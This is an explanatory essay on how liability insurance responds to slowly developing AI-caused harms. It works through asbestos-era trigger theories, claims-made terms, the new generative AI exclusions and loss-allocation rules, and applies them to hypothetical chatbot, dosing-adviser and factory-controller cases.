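Technology companies often buy a separate policy for errors in their products and services. According to Barnes & Thornburg, these policies often exclude bodily injury and typically define it to include emotional distress. A chatbot developer facing a claim for emotional distress could therefore have no coverage under either policy, because its general insurer could deny that distress is a bodily injury and its technology insurer could exclude it as one.

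Another problem is whether insurance covers the cost of dealing with other people's injuries. The school districts suing Meta, for example, want to recover what they spent on students' mental health. General policies cover damages "because of" bodily injury, and Barnes & Thornburg reports that most courts read those words to include such costs. Delaware's Supreme Court took a narrower view in 2022, when it held that insurers did not have to defend the pharmacy chain Rite Aid against Ohio counties seeking to recover their costs from the opioid epidemic. Rennie did not need to decide the point in Meta's case.

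When a biased tool rejects a job applicant, the applicant loses wages and opportunities. A general liability policy will rarely cover the claim, even though the date of the rejection is easy to prove, because lost money alone is neither bodily injury nor property damage. The employer would need employment practices insurance, and the tool's supplier would need insurance for professional errors. Insurers usually sell both on a claims-made basis, so the year of the claim matters more than the year of the rejection.

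Lost data usually falls outside a general policy as well. Under the standard American wording since 2001, electronic data is not tangible property. If an attacker uses a flaw in AI-written code to wipe a customer's database, the customer has probably suffered no property damage as the policy defines it. But the loss of use of a factory machine may count as property damage if the attack also stops the machine.

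### When does a slow injury happen?

If a machine crushes a worker's hand in 2028, the 2028 policy applies. A disease that develops over thirty years is much harder to assign to a policy year. Between 1980 and 1984, American federal appeals courts gave four different answers about when such an injury happens, although the policies had very similar wording. Insurance lawyers call these answers exposure, manifestation, injury in fact and continuous trigger.

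**Exposure.** In *Insurance Co. of North America v. Forty-Eight Insulations, Inc.* (1980), the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, had to decide which of five insurers should pay for a manufacturer facing more than 1,370 asbestos suits. The policies covered bodily injury that occurred during the policy period. Medical experts agreed that tissue damage starts shortly after a worker first inhales asbestos and worsens with each further dose. The court therefore treated each year a worker breathed the company's asbestos as a year of injury.

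One doctor called it "a judgment call" whether such early damage was already a disease. A specialist looking at tissue under a microscope would say it was, while a doctor examining a patient without symptoms might not. The court resolved the doubt against the insurers because they had written the policies. It also thought insurance should match liability. The manufacturer was liable because it had failed to warn workers for years, so its cover should reach back over those years.

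Under this theory, a company can claim under the policies it held while people were using its product, even if it could not buy insurance later. In an asbestos case, an insurer can avoid paying for a particular year by proving that the worker was not exposed to the company's asbestos that year or wore an effective respirator. A chatbot company's insurer might use account records to prove that someone did not use the product in 2029. If the company has deleted those records, the insurer may be unable to show that its 2029 policy does not apply.

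**Manifestation.** In *Eagle-Picher Industries, Inc. v. Liberty Mutual Insurance Company* (1982), the First Circuit held that an asbestos disease results when it becomes "reasonably capable of medical diagnosis", whether or not a doctor has diagnosed it. The policies covered an accident or exposure that "results, during the policy period, in bodily injury", and the court focused on when the injury resulted. The body may expel fibres before they lodge in the lung. One expert testified that over 90 percent of city dwellers have scarring from asbestos, and most of them never become ill. The court thought that nobody would describe such a person as injured.

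That test proved hard to apply. When the same case returned five years later, the First Circuit admitted that working out when a disease could have been diagnosed was "no easy task". Layton argues in *Manifestation* that the 1982 decision misapplied both the medical evidence and the principles for interpreting contracts.

The manifestation theory suited Eagle-Picher, which had no liability insurance for asbestos until 1968, after most of the harmful exposure had taken place. The exposure theory suited Forty-Eight Insulations, which had been insured since 1955. Each court therefore chose the theory that gave the manufacturer before it more cover, and the First Circuit remarked that the Sixth could hardly object to that. But an AI developer can't rely on the same treatment, because once a state's highest court has adopted a theory, other judges in that state will normally apply it regardless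 of who benefits.

**Injury in fact.** In *American Home Products v. Liberty Mutual* (1984), a federal appeals court in New York considered a drug maker's liability for several medicines, including DES. The company's insurance policies required an occurrence that resulted in injury during the policy period. The court read this to mean real injury, which experts could prove later even if no doctor had noticed it at the time. One drug may do damage within days and another only after years, so the court did not assume that taking a drug was itself an injury.

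Whether the company or its insurer gains depends on the medical evidence. In *Forty-Eight Insulations*, the Sixth Circuit considered a similar approach that would have required a hearing in each case to establish when asbestosis began. All the parties opposed it because thousands of hearings would have cost too much and doctors could rarely give a precise date so long afterward. The cost is a smaller problem when hospitals have already tested patients regularly, as in the dosing case.

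The D.C. Circuit adopted a **continuous trigger** in *Keene Corporation v. Insurance Company of North America* (1981), which involved a manufacturer facing more than 6,000 suits. The court thought that words such as "injury" were too imprecise to fix one moment in a slow disease. It reasoned instead that Keene, when it bought the policies, could reasonably have expected them to free it from liability for injuries it could not have known about. It treated the disease as a single process of injury, so every policy from the first inhalation to the appearance of the disease applied. This included policies for years after exposure had stopped, because fibres in the lung were still doing damage.

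The D.C. Circuit also worried that a manifestation rule would let insurers keep the premiums from earlier years and leave Keene to pay for thousands of diseases that had already begun. Insurers had stopped selling adequate asbestos coverage in about 1976, when the dangers were widely known. Under the same rule, insurers could add AI exclusions once they saw claims coming and avoid paying for harms that had already begun.

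California's Supreme Court adopted a continuous trigger in *Montrose Chemical v. Admiral Insurance* (1995), a case about pollution by a maker of the pesticide DDT. Admiral began insuring Montrose in October 1982, decades after the pollution started, but its policies covered injury and damage that occurred during the policy periods. The court held that continuing harm could trigger every policy in force while it lasted. Admiral could not deny coverage just because Montrose already knew there was a problem, since Montrose's legal liability was still uncertain. This precedent will matter to the many AI developers based in California.

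Insurers responded by changing the standard wording of American general liability policies, which now usually exclude injury that the customer knew about, even in part, before the policy began. A developer that learns in November 2028 that a particular patient's kidneys are failing may therefore have no cover for that patient under a policy starting in January 2029. Its 2028 policy can still cover the injury, including any later worsening.

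American courts now most commonly apply a continuous trigger to injuries that develop slowly under liability policies, and few still use a manifestation trigger. This benefits the policyholder because more policies become available. An insurer that sold a single policy may have to contribute to injuries that mostly developed before or after the policy year.

### The English answer

English courts have put more weight on the kind of policy. In *Durham v BAI* (2012), a case about employers' liability insurance and mesothelioma, some policies covered injury "sustained" during the policy year and others covered disease "contracted" during it. The insurers argued that a worker sustains mesothelioma only when a tumour develops, often decades after he breathed in asbestos fibres. By then his employer might have closed or stopped buying insurance.

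The UK Supreme Court held that both words referred to the time of exposure. Employers had bought each policy to cover that year's work, and insurers had commonly based the premium on that year's wages. The medical premise was almost the opposite of the one in *Forty-Eight Insulations*. The judges thought the purpose of the policies mattered more, so they did not need to find that fibres damage the body straight away. The ruling benefited workers and their employers, and the insurers that had covered the factories decades earlier had to pay.

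Lord Phillips dissented on a different point. Under *Fairchild*, an employer can be liable for mesothelioma even if nobody can prove that its asbestos caused the disease. Phillips concluded that such an employer is liable for creating a risk, and that an insurer which had agreed to cover liability for disease had not agreed to cover liability for creating a risk. The majority considered the link between the exposure and the disease close enough, because the employer had exposed the worker and the worker had become ill. If English judges ever extend *Fairchild* to companies whose chatbots all raised the same risk, insurers will surely repeat Phillips's argument.

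*Durham* may be of little use to an AI developer whose customers are hurt, because the developer would claim under public or product liability insurance. In *Bolton v Municipal Mutual* (2006), the Court of Appeal considered a public liability policy that covered injury occurring during the year. It held that mesothelioma occurred when the tumour began to grow, not at exposure or diagnosis. This approach is close to injury in fact. The same fibres can therefore trigger a 1965 employers' liability policy if they harm an employee and a 1985 public liability policy if they harm a neighbour.

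### Parts that will fail later

All of these cases involved a disease that was already developing, but a dormant fault in an AI system injures nobody until something sets it off. The nearest precedent for that kind of fault concerns plumbing.

Between 1979 and 1986, a subsidiary of the American company Eljer sold a plumbing system called Qest, which builders put into hundreds of thousands of homes. Some of the systems leaked years later. Other owners sued even though their pipes had not leaked, because they expected trouble and their homes had lost value. Eljer's liability policies covered physical injury to property during the policy period, so the courts had to decide whether a house was injured when a plumber installed the defective system or only when the system leaked.

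In *Eljer Manufacturing v. Liberty Mutual* (1992), a federal appeals court in Chicago chose the date of installation. Judge Richard Posner compared the pipes to a time bomb in an aircraft's luggage compartment and to a pacemaker that works now but will stop in an hour. The court was predicting how Illinois courts would rule, but the Illinois Supreme Court disagreed in *Travelers v. Eljer* (2001). It held that property suffers physical injury when its appearance, shape, colour or other material dimension changes. Under that test, a pipe that still carries water has not physically injured the house.

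Suppose a factory installs an AI controller in 2027 and a dormant fault wrecks the production line in 2035. On Posner's reasoning, the developer could claim from its 2027 insurer, because the factory was damaged when the controller was installed. Under the 2001 decision, it would have to claim from its 2035 insurer. That decision is authoritative in Illinois and fits the word "physical" better. Posner's view is harder to defend for software than for pipes, because installing a program barely alters a machine physically and an update may replace the program a month later.

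The 1992 case concerned houses, so it is even less help to a worker whom the controller injures in 2035. The worker was healthy until the accident and merely worked near a machine, so the pacemaker comparison does not fit. That comparison might apply to a patient with an AI-controlled implant, if a court accepted that surgeons had injured the patient by putting a faulty device into the body.

For most dormant faults, the exposure, manifestation, injury-in-fact and continuous-trigger theories all select the policy for the year of the accident. The exposure theory depends on damage that starts almost at once, and a dormant fault causes no such damage. A developer's lawyer could try to extend *Keene* by arguing that installation begins a process of injury, but the process in *Keene* took place inside a worker's lungs. The developer may therefore have paid premiums for eight years and still have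 no cover if the accident happens in the ninth year and that year's policy excludes AI.

### Missed tumours and long conversations

When a system slowly gets worse, coverage depends on the dates of each victim's injury. If a scan-reading tool misses a patient's tumour in 2030, the injury begins when the delay in treatment makes the patient worse off, which may be weeks or months after the scan. The patient's claim can't trigger the developer's 2027 policy, even if the tool's accuracy had already begun to fall that year. Under a continuous trigger, every policy in force from the start of the injury to its discovery may apply. Under a manifestation trigger, the only policy that applies is the one for the year in which a doctor could have diagnosed the untreated cancer.

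A long series of chatbot conversations resembles asbestos exposure more closely. The Sixth Circuit could adopt the exposure theory because doctors agreed about what happens soon after a worker inhales fibres, but no comparable evidence shows that a user is injured in the first weeks of talking to a companion chatbot. An insurer that covered those weeks will argue that they were harmless, and for many users this may well be true.

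The theories could give different results in a case like K.G.M.'s. Under the exposure theory, policies from most of her childhood could respond. Under the manifestation theory, only policies from the year in which her depression or anxiety first became diagnosable would respond. Under the injury-in-fact theory, experts would have to reconstruct her health from school and medical records. The jury did not decide when her injuries began, so that question will remain unresolved between Meta and its insurers even if an appeals court finds that there was an accident.

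A claim for cover can succeed even when usage records are missing. *Keene* dealt with workers who could not show which manufacturer's asbestos they had breathed in which year. The court presumed that they had been exposed to each defendant's products throughout, and left it to insurers to prove otherwise. A similar presumption would suit a user who remembers talking to three chatbots between 2028 and 2031 but can't say which one they used in which months. Insurers would then have a strong reason to ask their customers to keep logs.

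### The triggered years in the dosing case

If the dosing adviser's recommendations were a mistake and the court accepts them as an accident, only the dates remain in dispute, because the kidney damage is a bodily injury. The adviser was in use from 2027 to 2029, the damage continued after it was withdrawn, and the diagnosis came in December 2031.

| Theory | Years triggered | Policies that can respond |
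|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 2027 to 2029 | 2027, 2028 and 2029 |
| Manifestation | 2031 | None, because the 2031 policy excludes AI |
| Continuous trigger | 2027 to 2031 | 2027, 2028 and 2029 |
| Injury in fact, if experts show that damage began in 2028 | 2028 to 2031 | 2028 and 2029 |

Exposure and continuous trigger bring in the same three policies only because the developer's 2030 and 2031 policies exclude AI. If it had bought full cover for those years, continuous trigger would give it five policies. Manifestation leaves the developer with no cover, although it was insured the whole time hospitals used its product. The D.C. Circuit wanted to prevent this outcome in *Keene*.

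The developer might still get coverage under manifestation by using the blood tests. In *Eagle-Picher*, the relevant date was when a doctor could have diagnosed the disease. Doctors can usually diagnose chronic kidney disease once poor results have lasted three months. If a patient's results had been poor enough for that long by the autumn of 2029, the developer could argue that the 2029 policy should respond. The same evidence could hurt the hospital, because it would suggest that its doctors missed the disease for two years.

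The injury-in-fact trigger also depends on the blood tests. The early patient in the timeline began losing kidney function within weeks of the first doses in 2027, so the 2027 policy responds too. If experts instead found that damage began in 2028, after the kidneys had tolerated the excess doses for a year, the 2027 insurer would owe nothing for that patient. A patient who first received the advice in March 2029 could trigger only the 2029 policy under exposure, injury in fact or continuous trigger, again because of the later exclusions. With 200 patients, the developer may therefore need 200 sets of dates before it knows what to claim from each insurer.

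The law governing the insurance contracts determines which theory applies, not the location of the hospitals. This is why a Delaware judge applied California law to Meta's policies. A developer can look up which theory applies when it buys a policy, while it may still be able to negotiate the wording. By December 2031, it will have to accept whatever theory that law provides.

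## Handling claims-made policies and AI exclusions

Trigger theories matter for occurrence policies, but a claims-made insurer looks mainly at the date of the claim, so nobody has to decide in which year a patient's kidneys began to fail. According to Hinshaw's *Washington Supreme Court Strikes Down A “Claims-Made” Policy Issued To A Contractor*, a law firm's case note, claims-made policies entered the American general liability market in the mid-1980s in response to court rulings on long-tail injuries. Insurance Journal (2016) explains that insurers wanted to end the uncertainty over which policies, and how many, a slowly developing loss would trigger.

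The claims-made form also lets an insurer close its books on a year much sooner, but the policyholder must still have suitable insurance when a late claim arrives. Stanovich (2023) notes in *Claims-Made Policies* that many businesses never accepted this tradeoff and that most general liability policies still use the occurrence form.

Professional and technology insurers switched to claims-made policies because a bad piece of advice or code may have no obvious date of injury, and the customer often loses only money. AI developers usually buy claims-made technology errors and omissions (E&O) insurance, which covers failures in their products and services. Fenwick's *The End of ‘Silent AI’?* describes E&O as the insurance that has traditionally covered claims over software errors.

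### Terms that decide a late claim

A retroactive date excludes events before it, but policies differ on which event counts. In a claims-made general liability policy, the injury or damage must come after the date, while in an E&O policy, the error usually must. Suppose a developer trains a faulty controller in 2027, the fault wrecks a customer's production line in 2035, and the developer's general liability and E&O policies for 2035 both have a retroactive date of 2030. The general liability insurer can't use that date to refuse the claim, because the damage came after it, but the E&O insurer can, because the error came before it.

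Insurers often set the retroactive date at the start of the policy. If they move it forward every year, the harm and the claim must fall in the same twelve months, which makes the policy almost useless for injuries that develop slowly. Washington's Supreme Court struck down one such policy, sold to a building contractor, on public policy grounds.

Many claims-made policies also require the policyholder to report a claim before the policy ends or shortly afterwards. Most American courts excuse late notice under an occurrence policy unless the delay hurt the insurer. According to the law firm Carlton Fields, they seldom excuse a missed reporting deadline in a claims-made policy, because they treat the deadline as part of what the insurer agreed to cover. A developer that receives a demand letter in December and forwards it in March may lose its cover.

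A policyholder can often protect itself before anyone makes a claim. Under a notice-of-circumstances clause, it tells its current insurer about a problem that may lead to claims, and the insurer treats any later claim over that problem as if it had been made during the current policy period. This suits AI harms that surface late, because a developer may find a fault in its own tests years before a customer notices it. Insurers usually want to know what went wrong, when, and whom it may have hurt, so a list of everything the model gets wrong probably won't be enough. Not reporting a fault is risky because next year's policy may exclude faults the developer already knew about.

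An extended reporting period, or "tail", gives the policyholder more time to report claims after a policy ends, but only for events that happened before it ended. The standard American claims-made general liability form includes a free tail of 60 days, or five years for events the policyholder reports within those 60 days. The policyholder can also buy a tail of unlimited length for up to twice the annual premium. E&O tails more often last one to six years. A developer that closed at the end of 2029 with a six-year tail would be covered for claims until the end of 2035, but some users of the dosing adviser could sue until the start of 2054.

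### Eighteen months of declining output

In *When AI quietly breaks things, who pays?*, a 2026 Help Net Security interview, David Halbreich considers a customer who discovers that a model's output has been getting worse for 18 months. Halbreich, a Reed Smith partner who represents policyholders in disputes with insurers, says that the date of the claim determines which policy applies, and that the date of the errors matters only if that policy has a retroactive date.

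Suppose an AI system's output starts to decline in July 2028, the customer notices at the end of December 2029, and the developer receives the claim in February 2030. The developer's 2030 policy can cover the claim if its retroactive date is 1 July 2028 or earlier. If the date is 1 January 2029, the insurer can refuse to pay for the first six months, and some policies exclude an entire series of connected errors if the first occurred before the retroactive date. An investigator then has to establish when the output first fell below standard, the kind of question claims-made insurance was meant to avoid.

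Halbreich advises AI companies to push the retroactive date back as far as possible. Insurers often set it at the day they first covered the company, but a company that had earlier cover from another insurer can often persuade them to date it from that cover. This is one reason not to let claims-made cover lapse, even for a year in which nothing seems to go wrong.

### When two claims count as one

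Most claims-made policies have a related-claims clause, which treats claims over the same or connected errors as a single claim made when the first one arrived. Suppose a developer buys a policy with a $5 million limit each year. Customer A claims in 2029, and the settlement uses up that year's limit. Customer B claims $4 million in 2030 over the same fault. If the claims are related, B's claim falls under the exhausted 2029 policy, and the developer has to pay the $4 million itself even though its 2030 limit is unused.

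The same clause can protect a developer whose newer policy excludes AI. If A's claim cost only $1 million, the 2029 policy has exactly enough left to cover B's.

| A's claim in 2029 | The 2030 policy | Insurance for B if the claims are related | Insurance for B if they are unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5m | Covers AI | None | $4m |
| $1m | Excludes AI | $4m | None |
| $5m | Excludes AI | None | None |

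Halbreich points out that relation back helps only if the developer reported the earlier claim properly and the old policy has money left. A claims handler should therefore check both policies before deciding how to describe the fault.

Policies define "related" differently, but many ask whether the claims share a common fact or cause. An insurer can easily argue that they do when one set of model weights serves thousands of customers. Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, describes a badly calibrated vision system that passes an entire defective production run, which leads to thousands of identical claims instead of one bad unit. The argument is weaker if the customers used different versions of a model, or if each deployer's own instructions contributed to the harm. A developer that wins cover for B by proving a common cause may regret it when customer C claims in 2031, because C's claim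 would probably be assigned to 2029 as well.

### A merger in the middle

Halbreich finds that AI companies more often misjudge when their cover applies than what it includes, and gives mergers as the main example. Suppose a large developer buys a start-up on 1 July 2029. The start-up gets tail cover for claims about its conduct before that date, and the buyer arranges a new policy for later conduct. The start-up's billing model makes the same error every day from March to October 2029. In 2031, a hospital sues over all eight months.

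If a claim involves conduct both before and after 1 July, the tail insurer may refuse it because of the later conduct, and the new insurer may refuse it because of the earlier conduct. Insurance lawyers call this a straddle claim. AI companies seem especially exposed to it because a faulty model keeps running after a merger. The remedy is to read the two policies together before the sale and get one insurer to agree in writing to cover such claims.

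### The AI exclusions

The Insurance Services Office (ISO), which writes standard policy forms for American insurers, introduced three optional exclusions on 1 January 2026. PropertyCasualty360 (2025) reproduces their wording.

| Form | Excludes, if it arises out of generative AI |
|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", which includes defamation |
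| CG 40 48 | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Bodily injury and property damage under separate cover for products and completed work |

The forms define generative AI as a trained, machine-based system or model "with the ability to create content or responses". A chatbot plainly qualifies, but a tool that reads a scan and gives a probability of cancer might not. Although a probability is a response in ordinary English, people in insurance usually distinguish generative AI from systems that only analyse data. Courts tend to resolve real doubt against the insurer, so a developer whose dosing adviser gives only a number would have a better argument for coverage than one whose adviser writes a paragraph.

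Insurers can add the CG 40 47 and CG 40 48 exclusions to both occurrence and claims-made policies, according to Big “I”'s *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, a guide from an association of insurance agents. The policy type matters for late claims. If an insurer adds CG 40 47 to a 2030 occurrence policy, the developer loses cover for generative AI injuries that happen in 2030. With a 2030 claims-made policy, the developer loses cover for every generative AI injury claim made that year, even if the injury happened in 2027.

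A tail on the last policy without the exclusion would solve the problem. But the standard form gives the policyholder a right to a tail when the insurer ends the policy or moves its retroactive date forward, not when the insurer renews the policy with a new exclusion. A developer that expects an AI exclusion should negotiate for a tail and report any known faults before the old policy ends.

Some insurers have gone further than ISO. W. R. Berkley wrote an "absolute" exclusion for E&O, directors' and officers', and fiduciary policies that isn't limited to generative AI and bars claims over "any actual or alleged use, deployment, or development" of AI. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a paper from the think tank CSIS, points out that a weak allegation of AI use might be enough to remove cover. The law firm Lathrop GPM says absolute exclusions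 may also reach, among other things, a failure to spot someone else's AI-generated content. In July 2026, ISO confirmed it was also drafting exclusions for AI agents.

### How many policies exclude AI?

The available figures count filings, which are insurers' requests to state regulators to use a policy form. *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that Trades Coverage, an insurance marketplace, found 4,078 state-level records of generative AI exclusions by the end of July 2026, up from none in mid-2025. Of these, 2,369 were in force. An exclusion in force in one state could apply to thousands of policies there or to none. *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies* (Rosanes, 2026) also cites the 2,369 figure, which doesn't support the claim in its headline.

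Big “I”'s *Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026* explains that insurers often file a form just so they can use it later if they choose. AIG, for example, told regulators that generative AI claims would probably increase, but has said it has no current plans to use its exclusion. Carrier Management (2026) reported that in July, Joe Lam, a Verisk vice-president who helped write the ISO forms, did not know how many insurers were adopting them.

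Regulators have offered little resistance. CSIS cites a news report that regulators approved more than 80 percent of requests from subsidiaries of large insurers. The data firm Insuraviews found an approval rate of about 41 percent in early 2026, but fewer than 1 percent were refused, so many of the filings it counted may have been awaiting a decision.

Insuraviews also found that about 40 percent of the generative AI exclusions were for umbrella and excess policies, which pay once an ordinary policy reaches its limit. A developer could therefore be covered for only the first $8 million of an AI-related loss. By November, Lucas (2026) was warning brokers in *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* that exclusions were spreading through both general liability and E&O policies and that most clients had not checked theirs.

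### The dispute over "arising out of"

All three ISO forms exclude harm "arising out of" generative AI. Many American courts interpret those words broadly, even in an exclusion. In *Taurus Holdings v. U.S. Fidelity* (2005), cities had sued a gun maker over the cost of gun violence, and the gun maker's insurance policies excluded injury arising out of its products. Florida's Supreme Court held that the gun maker had no coverage because the phrase requires only some causal connection, more than coincidence but less than the direct cause tort law usually demands.

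An asbestos case, *General Refractories v. First State* (2017), is an even closer precedent. A federal appeals court applying Pennsylvania law held that an exclusion for losses "arising out of asbestos" applied to finished products that contained asbestos, because the losses would not have happened but for the asbestos. The manufacturer had argued that the exclusion applied only to raw asbestos. A company that builds someone else's language model into its own product should expect courts to read an AI exclusion the same way.

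The phrase leaves more room for argument when AI played a small part. Matt Levin of Trades Coverage warns that a contractor might use AI for a single estimate and find a later claim excluded. If a deck collapses because a chatbot's estimate led the contractor to use too few beams, the exclusion probably applies. If the deck collapses because a bolt rusted, even a broad reading of the exclusion shouldn't remove coverage, since the estimate didn't contribute to the collapse.

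Policyholders can also rely on the general rule that courts read exclusions narrowly. ProgramBusiness' *AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Draw Scrutiny as Litigation Expands* adds that an insurer may still have to defend a lawsuit that combines AI allegations with others. In *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared 55 kinds of AI threat with public information about insurance products. On a narrow reading, the ISO forms directly excluded three of the threats, while Berkley's absolute exclusion applied to 39. The researchers expect the ISO forms to exclude many more in practice.

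Lost records may help the policyholder. An insurer normally has to prove that an exclusion applies, and if a hospital's logs are gone by 2035, the insurer may struggle to show that a doctor used an AI system. Berkley's wording reduces that problem because it includes alleged use. As of July 2026, no leading case had tested the new AI exclusions.

### What the asbestos exclusions left behind

American insurers widely added asbestos exclusions to general liability policies in the mid-1980s. The exclusions ended new cover but could not change policies already sold. Suppose a worker breathed a manufacturer's asbestos from 1970 to 1990 and fell ill in 1995. The manufacturer's occurrence policies excluded asbestos from 1986. In a state with a continuous trigger, the sixteen policies from 1970 to 1985 could still cover the claim.

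Older occurrence policies that don't mention AI could create a similar problem, which insurers call "silent AI". Lathrop GPM suggests that the rush to add exclusions implies that policies without them may cover AI losses. Insurers will reply that the exclusions only clarify what they always intended. PropertyCasualty360's commentary on the ISO forms offers some support to both sides. It describes generative AI as an exposure that the standard policy's drafters never contemplated, but also says that adding an exclusion will generally reduce cover, which assumes there was some cover to reduce. A judge may give neither point much weight, since insurers could hardly clarify a form if doing so conceded every earlier claim.

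AI insurers are better protected than asbestos insurers were. Asbestos insurers sold general liability policies to asbestos companies for decades before excluding asbestos, whereas ISO's AI forms took effect about three years after ChatGPT appeared. An old occurrence policy usually won't cover an injury that a dormant fault first causes in 2035. Much of the insurance that software companies buy is claims-made, so a new exclusion can cut off claims over past errors as well as future ones.

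### Policies that cover AI by name

*Gen AI Risks for Businesses* (Jia, Eling and Wang, 2025) surveyed 600 people involved in buying corporate insurance and found that more than 90 percent saw a need for AI cover. Some insurers now sell it. CSIS reports limits of up to $25 million from Armilla and $50 million from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, so only the second policy could cover the whole $30 million loss in the dosing case. Some British insurers are adding express AI cover to their main commercial policies, according to Law360's *UK Carriers Tackle 'Silent AI' In Policy Updates*, while American insurers remain focused on exclusions.

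At least two of the new products cover late claims poorly. Testudo, which began selling AI insurance in January 2026, covers bodily injury and property damage from AI output on a claims-made basis. A company that drops the policy will therefore need tail coverage for injuries that surface later. Testudo also planned at first to turn away AI developers, reasoning that technology E&O policies already covered them. That reasoning looks weaker now that insurers are adding AI exclusions to those policies.

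Munich Re's aiSure, on sale since 2018, pays when a model's measured performance falls below an agreed level. It could have caught Halbreich's 18-month decline much earlier, provided someone was measuring. But it backs a developer's performance guarantee to its customers rather than compensating a patient who discovers an injury five years later.

Leung and colleagues found that insurers more often said publicly that they cover AI threats than that they exclude them. They call their count an upper bound because insurers generally don't publish their full policy wording. A buyer worried about late claims should ask for the retroactive date and the length and price of tail coverage before comparing limits.

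### The dosing case with claims-made cover

Suppose the developer of the dosing adviser had bought claims-made policies for 2027, 2028 and 2029 instead of occurrence policies. Each covers bodily injury up to $8 million and has a notice-of-circumstances clause. Every later policy excludes AI. The first patients claim in early 2032.

| What the developer did before the end of 2029 | Insurance for the patients |
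|---|---|
| Nothing | None |
| Bought a three-year tail with no extra limit | Up to $8m, for claims made by the end of 2032 |
| Gave valid notice of the fault | Up to $8m, for later claims over that fault whenever they arrive |

The developer's occurrence policies could provide up to $24 million in coverage even if it did nothing in 2029. Giving notice is the best of the claims-made options, but it depends on what the developer knew. If it withdrew the adviser because sales were poor and did not know that anyone's kidneys were failing, it had nothing to report.

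## Dividing the loss across policy years

Once a court has decided which policies cover a slow injury, it has to decide how much each one pays, which insurance lawyers call allocation. The kidney damage in the dosing case lasted from 2027 to 2031, and under a continuous trigger the developer can claim on its 2027, 2028 and 2029 policies. It had no coverage for such damage in 2030 or 2031. The three insurers will argue that the developer must bear the loss from those two years. The developer will reply that each insurer agreed to pay for the injury, which continued after the policy ended.

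To keep the sums simple, assume that all the patients began to suffer damage in early 2027 and that each policy has no deductible and pays at most $8 million in total.

### Making any insurer pay the whole loss

California designed and ran the Stringfellow Acid Pits, an industrial waste site that took in more than 30 million gallons between 1956 and 1972. The rock under the site was fractured, although a state geologist had reported that solid rock sealed the canyon floor. The waste escaped, and a federal court held the state liable for a clean-up that the state said might cost $700 million.

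The state had bought insurance from several companies. The trial judge ruled that each insurer was liable for the whole loss up to its limit, but that the state could collect only the limits for one policy period of its choice. That capped its recovery at $48 million. The state had already settled with other insurers for about $120 million, so the judge awarded it nothing.

In *State of Cal. v. Continental Insurance* (2012), the California Supreme Court refused to limit each insurer's liability to the damage that occurred during its policy period. The insurers had promised to pay "all sums" the state owed because of property damage. The words "during the policy period" appeared elsewhere, in the definition of an occurrence, and the court read them as a test of whether a policy applied, not as a limit on how much of the loss it covered. An insurer that paid the whole loss could then ask the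 others to contribute.

The court also allowed stacking, which meant that once the state had used up one policy's limit, it could move on to the next. The policies then worked like one policy with a combined limit. The judges saw nothing unfair in this, because the state had paid a premium for each policy. They added that insurers could prevent stacking by writing a clause against it.

Other courts use all sums without stacking. In *Keene*, the asbestos case that introduced the continuous trigger, the manufacturer could choose which policy would pay, but only one policy's limits applied to each injury. The ruling left some doubt about what "each injury" meant. If it meant each victim's claim, the developer of the dosing adviser could divide the patients among the 2027, 2028 and 2029 policies and still collect $24 million. If a court treated all the patients' damage as one injury, the developer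 would collect $8 million.

### Dividing by time

Boston Gas made gas from coal at a plant in Everett, Massachusetts, until about 1969, and tar leaked into the ground. A jury put the company's clean-up costs at about $6.2 million. One insurer, Century, had covered the company from 1951 to 1969. The federal trial judge applied the all-sums rule, which let Boston Gas recover under its best Century policy, with a $17 million limit. Under that ruling, the company would have recovered everything except the first $100,000.

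Writing for Massachusetts's highest court, Cordy (2009), in *Boston Gas Co. v. Century Indemnity Co*, rejected that approach. Cordy read "during the policy period" as limiting what the insurer had to pay, and doubted that any reasonable company would expect a one-year policy to cover decades of pollution. Where nobody can tell how much damage happened in each year, the court assumes that it was spread evenly:

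*Payment under one year's policy = total loss ÷ years of injury, up to the policy limit*

If a decade of pollution costs $1 million, each year's share is $100,000. The policyholder pays the share for any year it had no insurance. Reports in evidence showed contamination at Everett by 1950 and again in 2005. If the damage was spread evenly over those 55 years, Century, which insured 18 of them, would be responsible for about a third.

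Cordy called the even spread a fiction and wanted courts to use it only when they had nothing better. If the evidence shows how much damage happened in each year, a judge can divide the loss accordingly. Dividing it that way was rarely possible for tar in groundwater but may well be possible for kidney damage. Suppose blood tests show that 30 percent of the patients' damage happened in 2027, 25 percent in each of the next two years, and 10 percent in each of the last two. The 2027 policy's share would be $9 million, but it would pay only its $8 million limit. The other two policies would pay $7.5 million each, so the developer would bear $7 million instead of the $12 million under an even spread.

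### Dividing by time and limits

An even spread takes no account of how much insurance the company bought. A policy with a $1 million limit can owe as much as one with a $10 million limit that cost far more. The New Jersey Supreme Court's *Owens-Illinois, Inc. v. United Insurance* (1994), an asbestos case, therefore weighted each year by the amount of risk the company had insured or kept:

*Payment under one year's policy = total loss × that year's limit ÷ the limits for all years added together, up to the policy limit*

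For a year without insurance, a court-appointed expert estimates the risk the company kept. The court gave the example of an injury lasting nine years, with insurance limits of $2 million a year for the first three years and $3 million a year for the next three. The building's owners had no insurance for the last three, and the court valued their risk at $4 million a year. The total is $27 million, so the early insurers would pay 6/27 of the loss, the middle insurers 9/27 and the owners 12/27.

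In the dosing case, the result depends on the coverage limit the expert assigns to 2030 and 2031. At $8 million a year, the result is the same as under an even spread. But the expert might decide that a careful developer would have wanted $12 million a year by then, because the dangers of AI advice were better known. The limits would then total $48 million, and each insurer would pay $5 million and the developer $15 million. Cordy objected that injuries are not concentrated in the years with more coverage, and that this method raises the price of generous policies.

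States remain divided on the method. The California Supreme Court cited decisions from twelve states that used some form of pro rata allocation, and from six besides California that used all sums.

### What the policy says

New York's courts choose between pro rata and all sums allocation based on the policy's wording. In 2002, the state's highest court prorated a loss because the policies covered occurrences "during the policy period". In *Matter of Viking Pump, Inc* (Stein, 2016), the same court applied all sums to the policies of two pump companies facing asbestos claims. Those policies had non-cumulation clauses, which reduce a policy's limit by whatever an earlier policy has paid for the same loss. The clauses would have had no effect under pro rata, because two successive policies would never cover the same loss.

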